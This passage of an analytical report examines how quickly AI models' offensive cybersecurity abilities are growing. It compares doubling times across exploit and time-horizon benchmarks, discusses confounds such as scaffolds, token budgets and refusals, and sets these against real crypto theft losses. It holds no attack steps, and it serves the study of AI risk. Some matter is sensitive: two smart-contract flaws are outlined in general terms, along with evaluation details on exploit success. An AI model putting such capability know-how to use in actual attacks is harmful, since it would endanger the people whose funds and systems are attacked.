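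Differences in level wouldn't affect the doubling time if every set gave the same slope. CyberChainBench allows a rough check, because Huang and colleagues tested two consecutive Claude models on the same 200 exploit tasks. Exploit revenue was $24.2 million for Opus 4.6, from February 5, 2026, and $45.5 million for Opus 4.7, from April 16. It therefore grew 1.9-fold in 2.3 months, which is a doubling time of 2.5 months. Cheng and colleagues report a doubling time of 0.7 months for the same period, and at that rate revenue would have grown about tenfold.

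Two models are too few to establish a growth rate, and the comparison probably understates the difference between them. CyberChainBench provides both models with the flaw's location, and many of its thefts are old enough that accounts of them could be in both models' training data. But both sets draw on DeFiHackLabs and measure results in simulated dollars, and the larger set gives a doubling time more than three times as long as the smaller set's.

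## What differs between model releases besides capability

A doubling time compares models released at different times, but those models differ in more than capability. Newer models may also get better scaffolds, larger budgets or stricter safeguards. If these conditions change over time, they alter the slope of the trend and make capability appear to grow faster or slower than it does.

### What a release date records

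A model's release date depends on business decisions and safety checks as well as on training. If every model came out two months after its training ended, the trend line would move two months to the right and keep its slope. Uneven delays change the slope, especially over a short period. For five models spread evenly over four and a half months, with revenue doubling every 0.7 months, releasing the last one a month later would have raised the doubling time to about 0.8 months, and releasing it a month earlier would have lowered it to 0.6.

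Models are not always released in order of capability. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, nine days before it released the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

Versions of a model that share a name can differ in ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved during development, on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The later one completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier one had not completed,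 in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, chance alone would put the later checkpoint at least this far ahead on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. But Epoch AI also concluded that the version released in April was much stronger than the early one, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Which models the line goes through

The 2026 SCONE-bench chart includes only Anthropic's models. A single company's models are easier to test under similar conditions, but the trend then depends on that company's release schedule. The 2025 chart includes models from several companies, and its score for Opus 4.5 is based on 20 contracts instead of up to 34.

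Testers also need a frontier rule, which determines whether they fit the line to every model or only to those that were the best at the time. In the earlier example, the revenue of four models doubled every 2.0 months, from $10,000 to $640,000 over a year. If the developer had also released a small, cheap model in the last month, with revenue of $40,000, a line through all five models would give a doubling time of 3.1 months. Both figures are valid, but 2.0 months describes the best available model and 3.1 months describes the average release.

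AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each date. Its estimate before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, but it doesn't test the effect of selecting only the top scorers, which tends to favor models that scored well partly by luck.

### Scaffolds and reasoning settings

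*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* compared three models on their developers' own scaffolds and on OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In five of six comparisons, OpenCode raised the share of contract flaws that the model detected by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. In the sixth, it lowered the share by 1.7 points. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's scaffold raised the share by 16.7 points. The scaffold effect is smaller than the gain from that upgrade, but it could still distort a comparison of closely matched models. The effect is also uncertain, because most of the results come from single runs, and if each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would go the same way 22% of the time.

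The same study varied the reasoning setting, which controls how many tokens a model may use to think before it responds. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on the exploit tasks at the lowest setting and 29.2% at the highest. The paper suggests that the model overthinks simple attacks. Luck is at least as plausible, because the gap is two flaws out of 24 and the scores in between don't follow a pattern (16.7% at medium and 23.6% at high). In the detection task, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with more reasoning. Still, a chart based on the medium setting would have shown less than half the score at the lowest setting, a difference of 1.2 doublings.

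Some evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter little. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap resamples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

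In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and GPT-5 with Triframe, which proposes and rates several actions before each step. Putting every model in the same scaffold may therefore still favor some of them.

A scaffold can matter most when scores are near zero. ExploitBench tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. With the standard scaffold, only Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine. Cheng and colleagues note that one other model did so for two of the flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. A logarithmic axis can't show a score of zero, so that model would appear on the chart only with the proprietary scaffold.

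### Token budgets change the slope

The best-measured distortion comes from the limit on how many tokens a model may use per task. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months was for a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. A slope 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

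The token limit affects the slope because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore lowers the newest models' scores the most, because only they could have finished the longest tasks. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

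Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex. The model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token limit went from 2 million to 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is 1.8 doublings with no change of model. But Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed and kept its earlier successes, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

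Letting models use more tokens raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits on several benchmarks well above the usual levels. Scores rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the token limit will probably affect results when testers use attacks as problems.

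SCONE-bench limits each attempt to 60 minutes instead of capping tokens. A time limit also gives an advantage to models that run on faster computers. Newer Claude models need far fewer tokens per successful exploit, so they can try more ideas in the same hour.

Extra attempts can flatten the slope, because on SCONE-bench they helped older models more than newer ones. Two testers could both report a generous budget and still get different doubling times.

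### Refusals that look like failures

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test that counts refusals as failures underestimates what the models can do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on analyzing real software flaws, demonstrating them and writing exploits, and classed every request for an exploit as risky. Five of the seven closed models, whose weights aren't public, refused all the risky requests and 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open models rarely refused and had the highest success rates, at 59% to 64% on risky requests. Testers who treated these scores as a measure of skill would conclude that five leading closed models can't write exploits.

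Refusal rates also depend on the test. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time in one experiment but 13% of the time on hard challenges in another. Repeated attempts don't help if a model always refuses the same task, but if refusals are random, a model that refuses 62% of the time would refuse eight times in a row only 2% of the time.

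If safeguards become stricter from one release to the next, refusals flatten the measured capability trend or even reverse it. *PentestEval* (2025) avoided this problem by rerunning refused tasks and not counting the refusals as failures. This was easy because the models refused in only 6 of 648 runs. Rerunning won't work for a model that refuses every time, so testing such a model requires the developer's permission to switch off the safeguards.

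### Mythos Preview: a jump or a faster trend?

Even if testers controlled all these conditions, a handful of releases couldn't show whether progress had jumped once or had sped up. In June 2026, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5, released soon after Mythos Preview, about three months ahead (1 to 5).

The index combines tests with different rules. Most count a single attempt, but SCONE-bench allows eight, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. These differences matter little as long as each test applies the same rules to every model. When OpenAI changed the setup of its hacking exercises, Epoch AI treated the results before and after as separate benchmarks, so that the effect of the new setup wouldn't be mistaken for progress.

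A seven-month lead is consistent with very different future trends. Mythos Preview may have been an exception, with later models returning to the old trend. It may have been a permanent jump, with progress continuing at the old pace from a higher level, or the pace may have increased. If the pace increased when Opus 4.5 came out, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the field made 11.5 months of ordinary progress in that time, about 2.6 times the old pace.

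| Explanation | Lead in April 2026 | Lead in July 2026 | Lead in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptional model | 7 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Permanent jump | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Faster pace since late November 2025 | 7 months | 12 months | 16 months |

All three explanations fit Mythos Preview perfectly, and only data from later models can distinguish between them. One later model might not be enough, since the interval for Mythos Preview alone is ten months wide. AISI also found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above its earlier trend, and wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

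By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old line. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two models "seem like a break in the trend." A second such model from another company makes the first explanation unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other two.

The SCONE-bench results, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a faster trend, could also reflect a one-time gain. The earlier calculation for Truebit implies that a gain of two doublings for the newest two models could make a steady doubling time of 1.1 months look like 0.7. Six months later, the predictions from the two explanations would differ by about three doublings, enough to notice. The 12 contracts can't be used to check this because Mythos Preview had already exploited all of them.

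Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is well supported. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded on 15. Anthropic ran both models with the same time limit and instructions, and the gap is too large to be due to one or two lucky successes.

Epoch AI limited its conclusion to writing exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear because spending had changed at the same time as the model. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organizations that searched their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for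 transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

### Rerunning every model under the same conditions

The best remedy is to rerun all the models on the same problems with the same scaffold and budget. McFadyen and colleagues did this with six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks five times under each of two feedback conditions. To exclude lucky successes, the team counted a model as able to solve a task only if it did so in at least two runs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all five benchmarks, and also on AISI's hacking exercises, which used a similar setup. Better scaffolds and larger budgets therefore do not fully explain the progress on these tasks.

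Because a single budget can favor one generation, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a way to do part of this with one run per model. Testers give each model a large budget, then count only the successes that came within a lower limit. This method works only for budgets smaller than the one used, since a run that stopped at a low limit doesn't show what the model would have done with more.

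A controlled rerun of SCONE-bench would use only thefts that happened after the newest model's cutoff and give every model the same starting money, tools and number of attempts. The testers would report refusals separately. Before seeing the scores, they would choose the frontier rule and the date of any suspected change of pace. Anyone who picks that date after looking at the chart is likely to find an acceleration, although Opus 4.5 was a natural place for Cheng and colleagues to split their trend because the first study ended there.

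These controls don't make a small set reliable. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. In a set of 12 thefts, that would mean doing worse on one to four. If one of those accounted for most of the money, a better model could end up with a lower total.

Some problems remain even with a careful rerun. Companies withdraw old models, and the oldest models strongly affect the estimated growth rate. Losing the first of four evenly spaced models makes the estimate's standard error about 60% larger if the scatter stays the same. Outsiders may never get access to restricted models or early checkpoints. Even a model that is still on sale may have changed. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which accessed its models through an intermediary, cites evidence that some intermediaries provide different models from the ones they advertise.

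Testing old models in new scaffolds raises a different problem. Some models in the re-evaluation couldn't run reliably on OpenCode, and a scaffold designed around newer models may give older ones tools they can't use well. If an old model does work, its score shows what it can do with today's software, which may be more than anyone could get from it when it came out. Comparing such scores is the right way to measure progress in the models themselves. To measure how fast attackers' options grew, testers would need each model's score with the best scaffold of its own time, which they can't get if nobody ran the test then or kept the scaffold.

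## Growth rates from larger, controlled task suites

Several research groups estimate the growth of AI capability from time horizons on larger sets of tasks. They report doubling times of about three to six months for recent models, compared with 1.3 and 0.7 months in the two SCONE-bench studies.

### Cybersecurity tasks

In AISI's suite, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target, for example by attacking a website or reverse engineering a program. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

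AISI estimates the uncertainty in each model's horizon by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times, so its intervals account for luck in the choice of tasks, which the SCONE-bench intervals leave out. AISI's range for the trend, 4.1 to 5.0 months, comes from leaving out one model at a time, so it accounts for the choice of models but not of tasks.

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To calculate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model's success rate to fall below 80%. Without such tasks, AISI could tell that both models were far above its earlier trend, but not how far. Mythos Preview is also the newest model used in the 0.7-month estimate from SCONE-bench, so AISI's suite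 can't confirm or refute that rate.

Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder, it found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The 9.8-month average includes the faster growth since 2024, so growth before then must have been slower than that average. The best models Lyptus tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% time horizon of about three hours.

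Two earlier studies differ about tenfold in their estimates of the horizon itself. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five benchmarks whose tasks take people between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every 5 months, but the best models of mid-2025 had reached only 6 minutes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put the 50% horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Its data came from a public hacking competition in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one problem. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams.

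Those two horizons differ tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, although the studies were done within months of each other. Part of the gap may come from the tests. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists single attempts and weak estimates of human times among the limits of the earlier work. The competition covers only one date, so it can't give a growth rate. But Peters's doubling time of 5 months is close to those that AISI and Lyptus later found with more careful timing.

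### METR's software tasks

METR's January 2026 suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals METR hires to attempt them have an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts.

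These measurements have gaps. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, since METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR (2026) tested 14 models on this suite. The horizon doubled every 131 days (4.3 months, with an interval from 3.5 to 5.3 months) for models released since 2023, and every 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024.

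The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts. If a model's runs at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. More runs therefore add little information once a model has tried a task a few times. Many tasks are also variations on one another. The 228 tasks fall into only 79 families, and METR's bootstrap accounts for this grouping.

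Even with a suite this large, the slope depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous version had 170 tasks, most of which METR kept, and it gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. These changes made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. By comparison, the testers replaced every incident between the two SCONE-bench studies.

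By the spring of 2026, METR's suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

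METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, which is tenfold growth in a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check.

Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Exploits are like the checkable tasks because a simulated theft either brings in money or fails. Fast progress on software tasks is therefore more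 relevant to SCONE-bench than slower progress on research judgment.

### Why the slope holds up better than the horizons

Human completion times are noisy. In METR's data, a single person's time falls within about a factor of three of the task's typical time in 80% of cases, and an expert's estimate falls within a factor of four equally often. A doubling time estimated from such data is not necessarily as unreliable.

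ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

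An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line without making it steeper, much as an unusually easy selection of tasks does. If everyone METR hired was slow, so that every task's recorded length is too long by the same factor c, every model's horizon h is too long by c as well, and

log2(c × h) = log2(c) + log2(h)

Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor moves every point up by the same amount on a log scale, so the doubling time stays the same. Forecast dates move only a little, because growth soon makes up for a fixed factor. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a tenfold error in the horizons would shift a forecast by only about two years, given a doubling time of around seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would shift it by one year.

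Errors that differ between short and long tasks change the slope. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than if the people who attempted the short tasks had done them.

METR's January figures show how much this could matter. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Multiplying both horizons by 2.3 would not change the doubling time. But if only the long tasks had been timed on stronger people, who finished in half the time, Opus 4.5's corrected horizon would be 640 minutes. That would make 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

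Noise can also make growth look faster than it is. Some tasks count as very long only because the person who timed them was unusually slow, or because an expert guessed too high. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the newest models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 would hardly change. Lowering only the newest models' horizons by 30% would remove about half a doubling from the end of the trend line, so the true trend may be somewhat slower than the published one.

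In SCONE-bench, the largest errors are of the kind that changes the slope, because FPC and Truebit raised only the newer models' totals.

### The price of clean data

Larger suites also involve a trade-off between the amount of data and the risk of contamination. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 have public descriptions and solutions. Excluding these 34 tasks changes most models' 50% time horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

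Nearly all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimization problems of this type. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 0.7 of a doubling, while leaving out FPC lowered Opus 4.5's revenue on SCONE-bench by 4.2 doublings.

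A stricter filter can leave too little data for a forecast. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a reanalysis using only private tasks, in which the projected date for the trend's long-horizon milestone ranged from 2026 to 2047. The reanalysis also lacked the three earliest models, so its trend line covered fewer years as well as fewer tasks.

A 21-year range means that much of the original trend's apparent precision came from tasks that models could in principle have seen during training. The trend itself may still be right. A forecast from the full set depends on the argument that contamination was small, while a forecast from the private set is very wide. The SCONE-bench teams chose the strict filter but still published a doubling time to a tenth of a month.

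### Large sets of exploits

Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Both are closer to SCONE-bench than the time-horizon suites are, because they require working exploits.

ExploitGym's 898 flaws come from open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run its own code where the software should block it and retrieve a secret string as proof. In the main test, the testers switched off several of the software's defenses.

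Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks (1.7% of the set) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%). The number of successes therefore doubled about 3.4 times in the two months between their releases, or once every 0.6 months. These counts include only exploits of the intended flaw. If any route to the secret string counts, the totals are 36 and 226, and the doubling time is 0.8 months.

These rates are the best support for the pace that Cheng and colleagues found on SCONE-bench. No single flaw can dominate a count, and if the 898 flaws are independent, the range from sampling error is only 0.5 to 0.8 months under the narrower definition. A set 75 times as large gives a similar result, which is a reasonable argument for the 0.7-month figure.

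But the similarity is weak evidence of a trend. The ExploitGym rate comes from two models, one of which, Mythos Preview, was far ahead of trend on several tests at once. The growth also starts near zero, where small gains look large on a logarithmic scale. The pace couldn't have lasted either, because at one doubling every 0.6 months, models would have exploited all 898 flaws about six weeks after Mythos Preview came out. ExploitGym therefore measures the gap between two models precisely but gives little information about how fast later models would improve.

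ExploitBench divides an attack on V8 into 16 abilities on five levels, from triggering a flaw to taking full control of the engine. Every model could trigger the flaws, so a chart of the lowest level would show no growth. With the standard scaffold, only Mythos Preview reached the highest level, and it did so on 21 of the 41 flaws. A doubling time can't be calculated for a rise from zero to 21.

The growth rate on such a benchmark thus depends on which level the testers count. A time horizon reduces this problem because it combines tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that each model nearly always completes and some that it nearly always fails. Combining them requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' scores, such as how long the tasks take people.

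### Comparing the rates

Most time horizons refer to 50% reliability, while AISI uses 80%. In METR's model the two are connected:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the success curve. If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months. But METR warns that the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates. The same h and β determine both, so agreement between them is not additional evidence.

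The table also includes *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a separate set of machine-learning problems. A language model estimated how long people would need for each problem.

| Test | Data | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 thefts | Simulated dollars | 0.7 months since Opus 4.5 |
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 thefts, 10 models | Simulated dollars | 1.3 months |
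| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | The same | Success rate | 2.5 months |
| CyberChainBench | 200 thefts, 2 models | Simulated dollars | 2.5 months |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, 2 models | Number of working exploits | 0.6 months (0.5 to 0.8) |
| Kinniment and colleagues | METR's suite with longer tasks | Task length at 50% | 3.6 months |
| METR, January 2026 | 228 tasks, 14 models | Task length at 50% | 4.3 months since 2023 (3.5 to 5.3) |
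| AISI | Hacking tasks, over a third timed | Task length at 80% | 4.7 months (4.1 to 5.0 without any one model) |
| Peters | Five hacking benchmarks | Task length at 50% | About 5 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | Machine-learning problems | Task length | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks, ten experts | Task length at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |

Every row shows rapid improvement. Even the slowest rate, a doubling every 5.7 months, means more than fourfold growth in a year. The time-horizon studies agree fairly well, although different groups chose the tasks and the people. They aren't fully independent, since they all use METR's method and test many of the same models. A flaw in the method could affect all of them.

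Several of these groups found that growth has become faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a separate METR study of Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mythos Preview was released during the period that study covers. Cheng and colleagues report that the doubling time on SCONE-bench fell from 1.1 months to 0.7, a 1.6-fold increase in speed, which is within METR's interval. Other evidence therefore makes an acceleration in that period plausible, even though the 12 thefts can't establish it.

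### Why dollars and task lengths don't convert

A doubling in dollars and a doubling in task length are different amounts of progress, so the table does not show that models improved five times as fast at exploiting smart contracts as at writing software.

METR's success curve makes it possible to see what one would imply for the other. Suppose that an expert would need a time tᵢ to exploit contract i, which holds vᵢ dollars, and that a model takes everything if it succeeds. Its expected revenue is then

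Σ vᵢ × σ(β × (log h − log tᵢ))

For contracts far beyond the model's ability, the chance of success σ is almost proportional to h^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% give a β of about 1, so doubling h roughly doubles σ on these contracts. On easier ones, σ grows by a smaller factor because it can't exceed 100%. Expected revenue therefore at most doubles each time the horizon doubles, and usually grows by less. Allowing eight independent attempts doesn't raise this limit.

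By this reasoning, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months should produce revenue that doubles no faster than every 3.6 months. The published revenue growth rates are roughly three and five times as fast, so at least one assumption must fail for SCONE-bench. Skill at exploiting contracts may have grown faster than skill at software in general. Success at exploits may also depend more steeply on difficulty. If this steeper dependence were the whole explanation, β would have to be about 2.8 for revenue to double every 1.3 months and about 5 for it to double every 0.7 months.

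The assumption that a successful model takes everything is too simple, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took very different sums from FPC. A lucky success on one rich contract can also double actual revenue several times over, even if the model's chance of success has risen only slightly.

The task suites can't show how much each of these contributes, because they don't measure money. Cheng and colleagues give no human times for the 12 thefts, so their results can't connect time horizons to revenue either. If experts attempted the same thefts under the same conditions, testers could calculate a time horizon and a revenue total from the same runs. They could then see whether revenue grew quickly because models could carry out harder attacks or because a few of those attacks happened to pay very well.

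## Tests on contracts not yet attacked, and losses in the world

Researchers can study smart-contract theft without replaying past attacks, either by searching for flaws in contracts that nobody has attacked or by examining records of what thieves have taken.

### A scan of 2,849 contracts

On October 3, 2025, Xiao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 make one attempt to attack each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. They had started with all 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain in the previous six months. From these they kept, in turn, contracts that issued a standard kind of token (leaving 73,542), had at least one trade in September (39,000), had published source code (23,500), and had at least $1,000 available for trading (2,849).

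Both models found the same two flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a holder's rewards could also change data, because the developers had left out the keyword that prevents this. Each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract let people launch tokens and collected trading fees for them. If a token's creator named no beneficiary, anyone could claim the fees.

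The two exploits brought in $3,694 in simulation, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, for a profit of $218. The first flaw supplied about $2,500 of the revenue. A model that found only that flaw would have lost about $1,000, and one that found only the other would have lost more than $2,000. The first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available, a difference of 2.9 doublings with no change in the model or the code.

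A scan like this avoids two of the main problems with replayed thefts. Nobody had described these flaws, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training or looked them up. The contracts also weren't chosen because a thief had succeeded, so the cost includes searching contracts without flaws. But the filters favored small, recent tokens and probably removed contracts that thieves had emptied before October. This left the models to search contracts that earlier attackers had missed or ignored, which may have reduced the number of flaws they found.

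Two finds in 2,849 contracts is a rate of about one in 1,400, with a 95% interval from one in 12,000 to one in 400. This rate isn't comparable to a SCONE-bench success rate, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the contracts contained.

Estimating a growth rate requires results from models released at different times, and these two came out within two months of each other. Even repeating the test with a later model would be inconclusive, because the counts are so small. If that model found eight flaws in a new batch of the same size, the estimate would be two doublings, but the 95% interval would run from a slight decline to more than five doublings. At GPT-5's rate, finding 34 flaws, the number of thefts in the 2025 set, would require testing about 48,000 contracts and cost about $59,000. Only half that many contracts passed every filter but the last.

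### Later searches

Cheng and colleagues reported no second scan in May 2026, but other teams have searched live code with newer tools. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guides a language model with stored knowledge of past flaws and attacks. The system found 21 previously unknown flaws, and developers acknowledged or fixed 16 of them. *SmartMemory* (2026) produced 69 warnings in a search of 325 applications, and experts judged 36 of them to be exploitable flaws. *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (2026) reports that a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs, found 213 flaws in 15,132 individual contracts.

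These results can't be combined into a trend. The fuzzer found 20 times as many flaws per contract as GPT-5, but the two searches covered different contracts and used different standards for what counts as a flaw. Dollar figures don't show a clear trend either. Liang and colleagues say their findings helped secure $70.6 million and earned $2,900 in bug bounties, which developers pay for reports of flaws. Compared with the $3,694 of October 2025, the first figure implies 14 doublings in about seven months and the second implies a decline.

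Counts of possible flaws are even less informative. In August 2026, volunteers directing AI agents collected 4,962 possible flaws from 390 Bitcoin-related projects in about 30 hours, according to InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026). The volunteers had confirmed only about 21% of these by running code that triggered the flaw.

### What thieves have taken

Many of the largest crypto thefts don't involve flawed code. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, worth $7.76 billion in total. Stolen keys accounted for 24.4% of the losses, and phishing and other deception for 19.5%. Beyer gives yearly totals, but a breakdown by cause only for the whole period.

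TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto transactions, separates attacks on code from attacks on infrastructure, such as keys and wallets. Its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) attributes $2.2 billion of 2025's losses to infrastructure attacks, $350 million to code exploits, and $277 million to protocol attacks, a separate category that may also include some thefts like those in SCONE-bench.

TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) puts losses for the first half of 2026 at $972 million, about 76% of it from infrastructure attacks. Subtracting a $24 million theft by physical coercion from the rest leaves at most about $210 million for flawed code. The security firm Blockaid found a similar split, attributing 74% of losses to operational attacks, according to Unchained (2026). The remainder is about $280 million.

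The table also includes figures from the security firm SlowMist, as reported by NewsBTC (2025), for all kinds of theft from decentralized finance (DeFi). DeFi consists of trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts.

| Period | All thefts in Beyer | DeFi thefts in NewsBTC | Code and protocol attacks in TRM Labs' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.91 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion | – | – |
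| 2024 | $1.08 billion | $1.03 billion | – |
| 2025 | $2.36 billion | $649 million | $627 million |
| 2026 | $0.13 billion (to March 27) | – | At most $210 million (to June 30) |

No column shows steady exponential growth. The jump in Beyer's total for 2025 comes from a single phishing attack on the exchange Bybit, which lost $1.44 billion.

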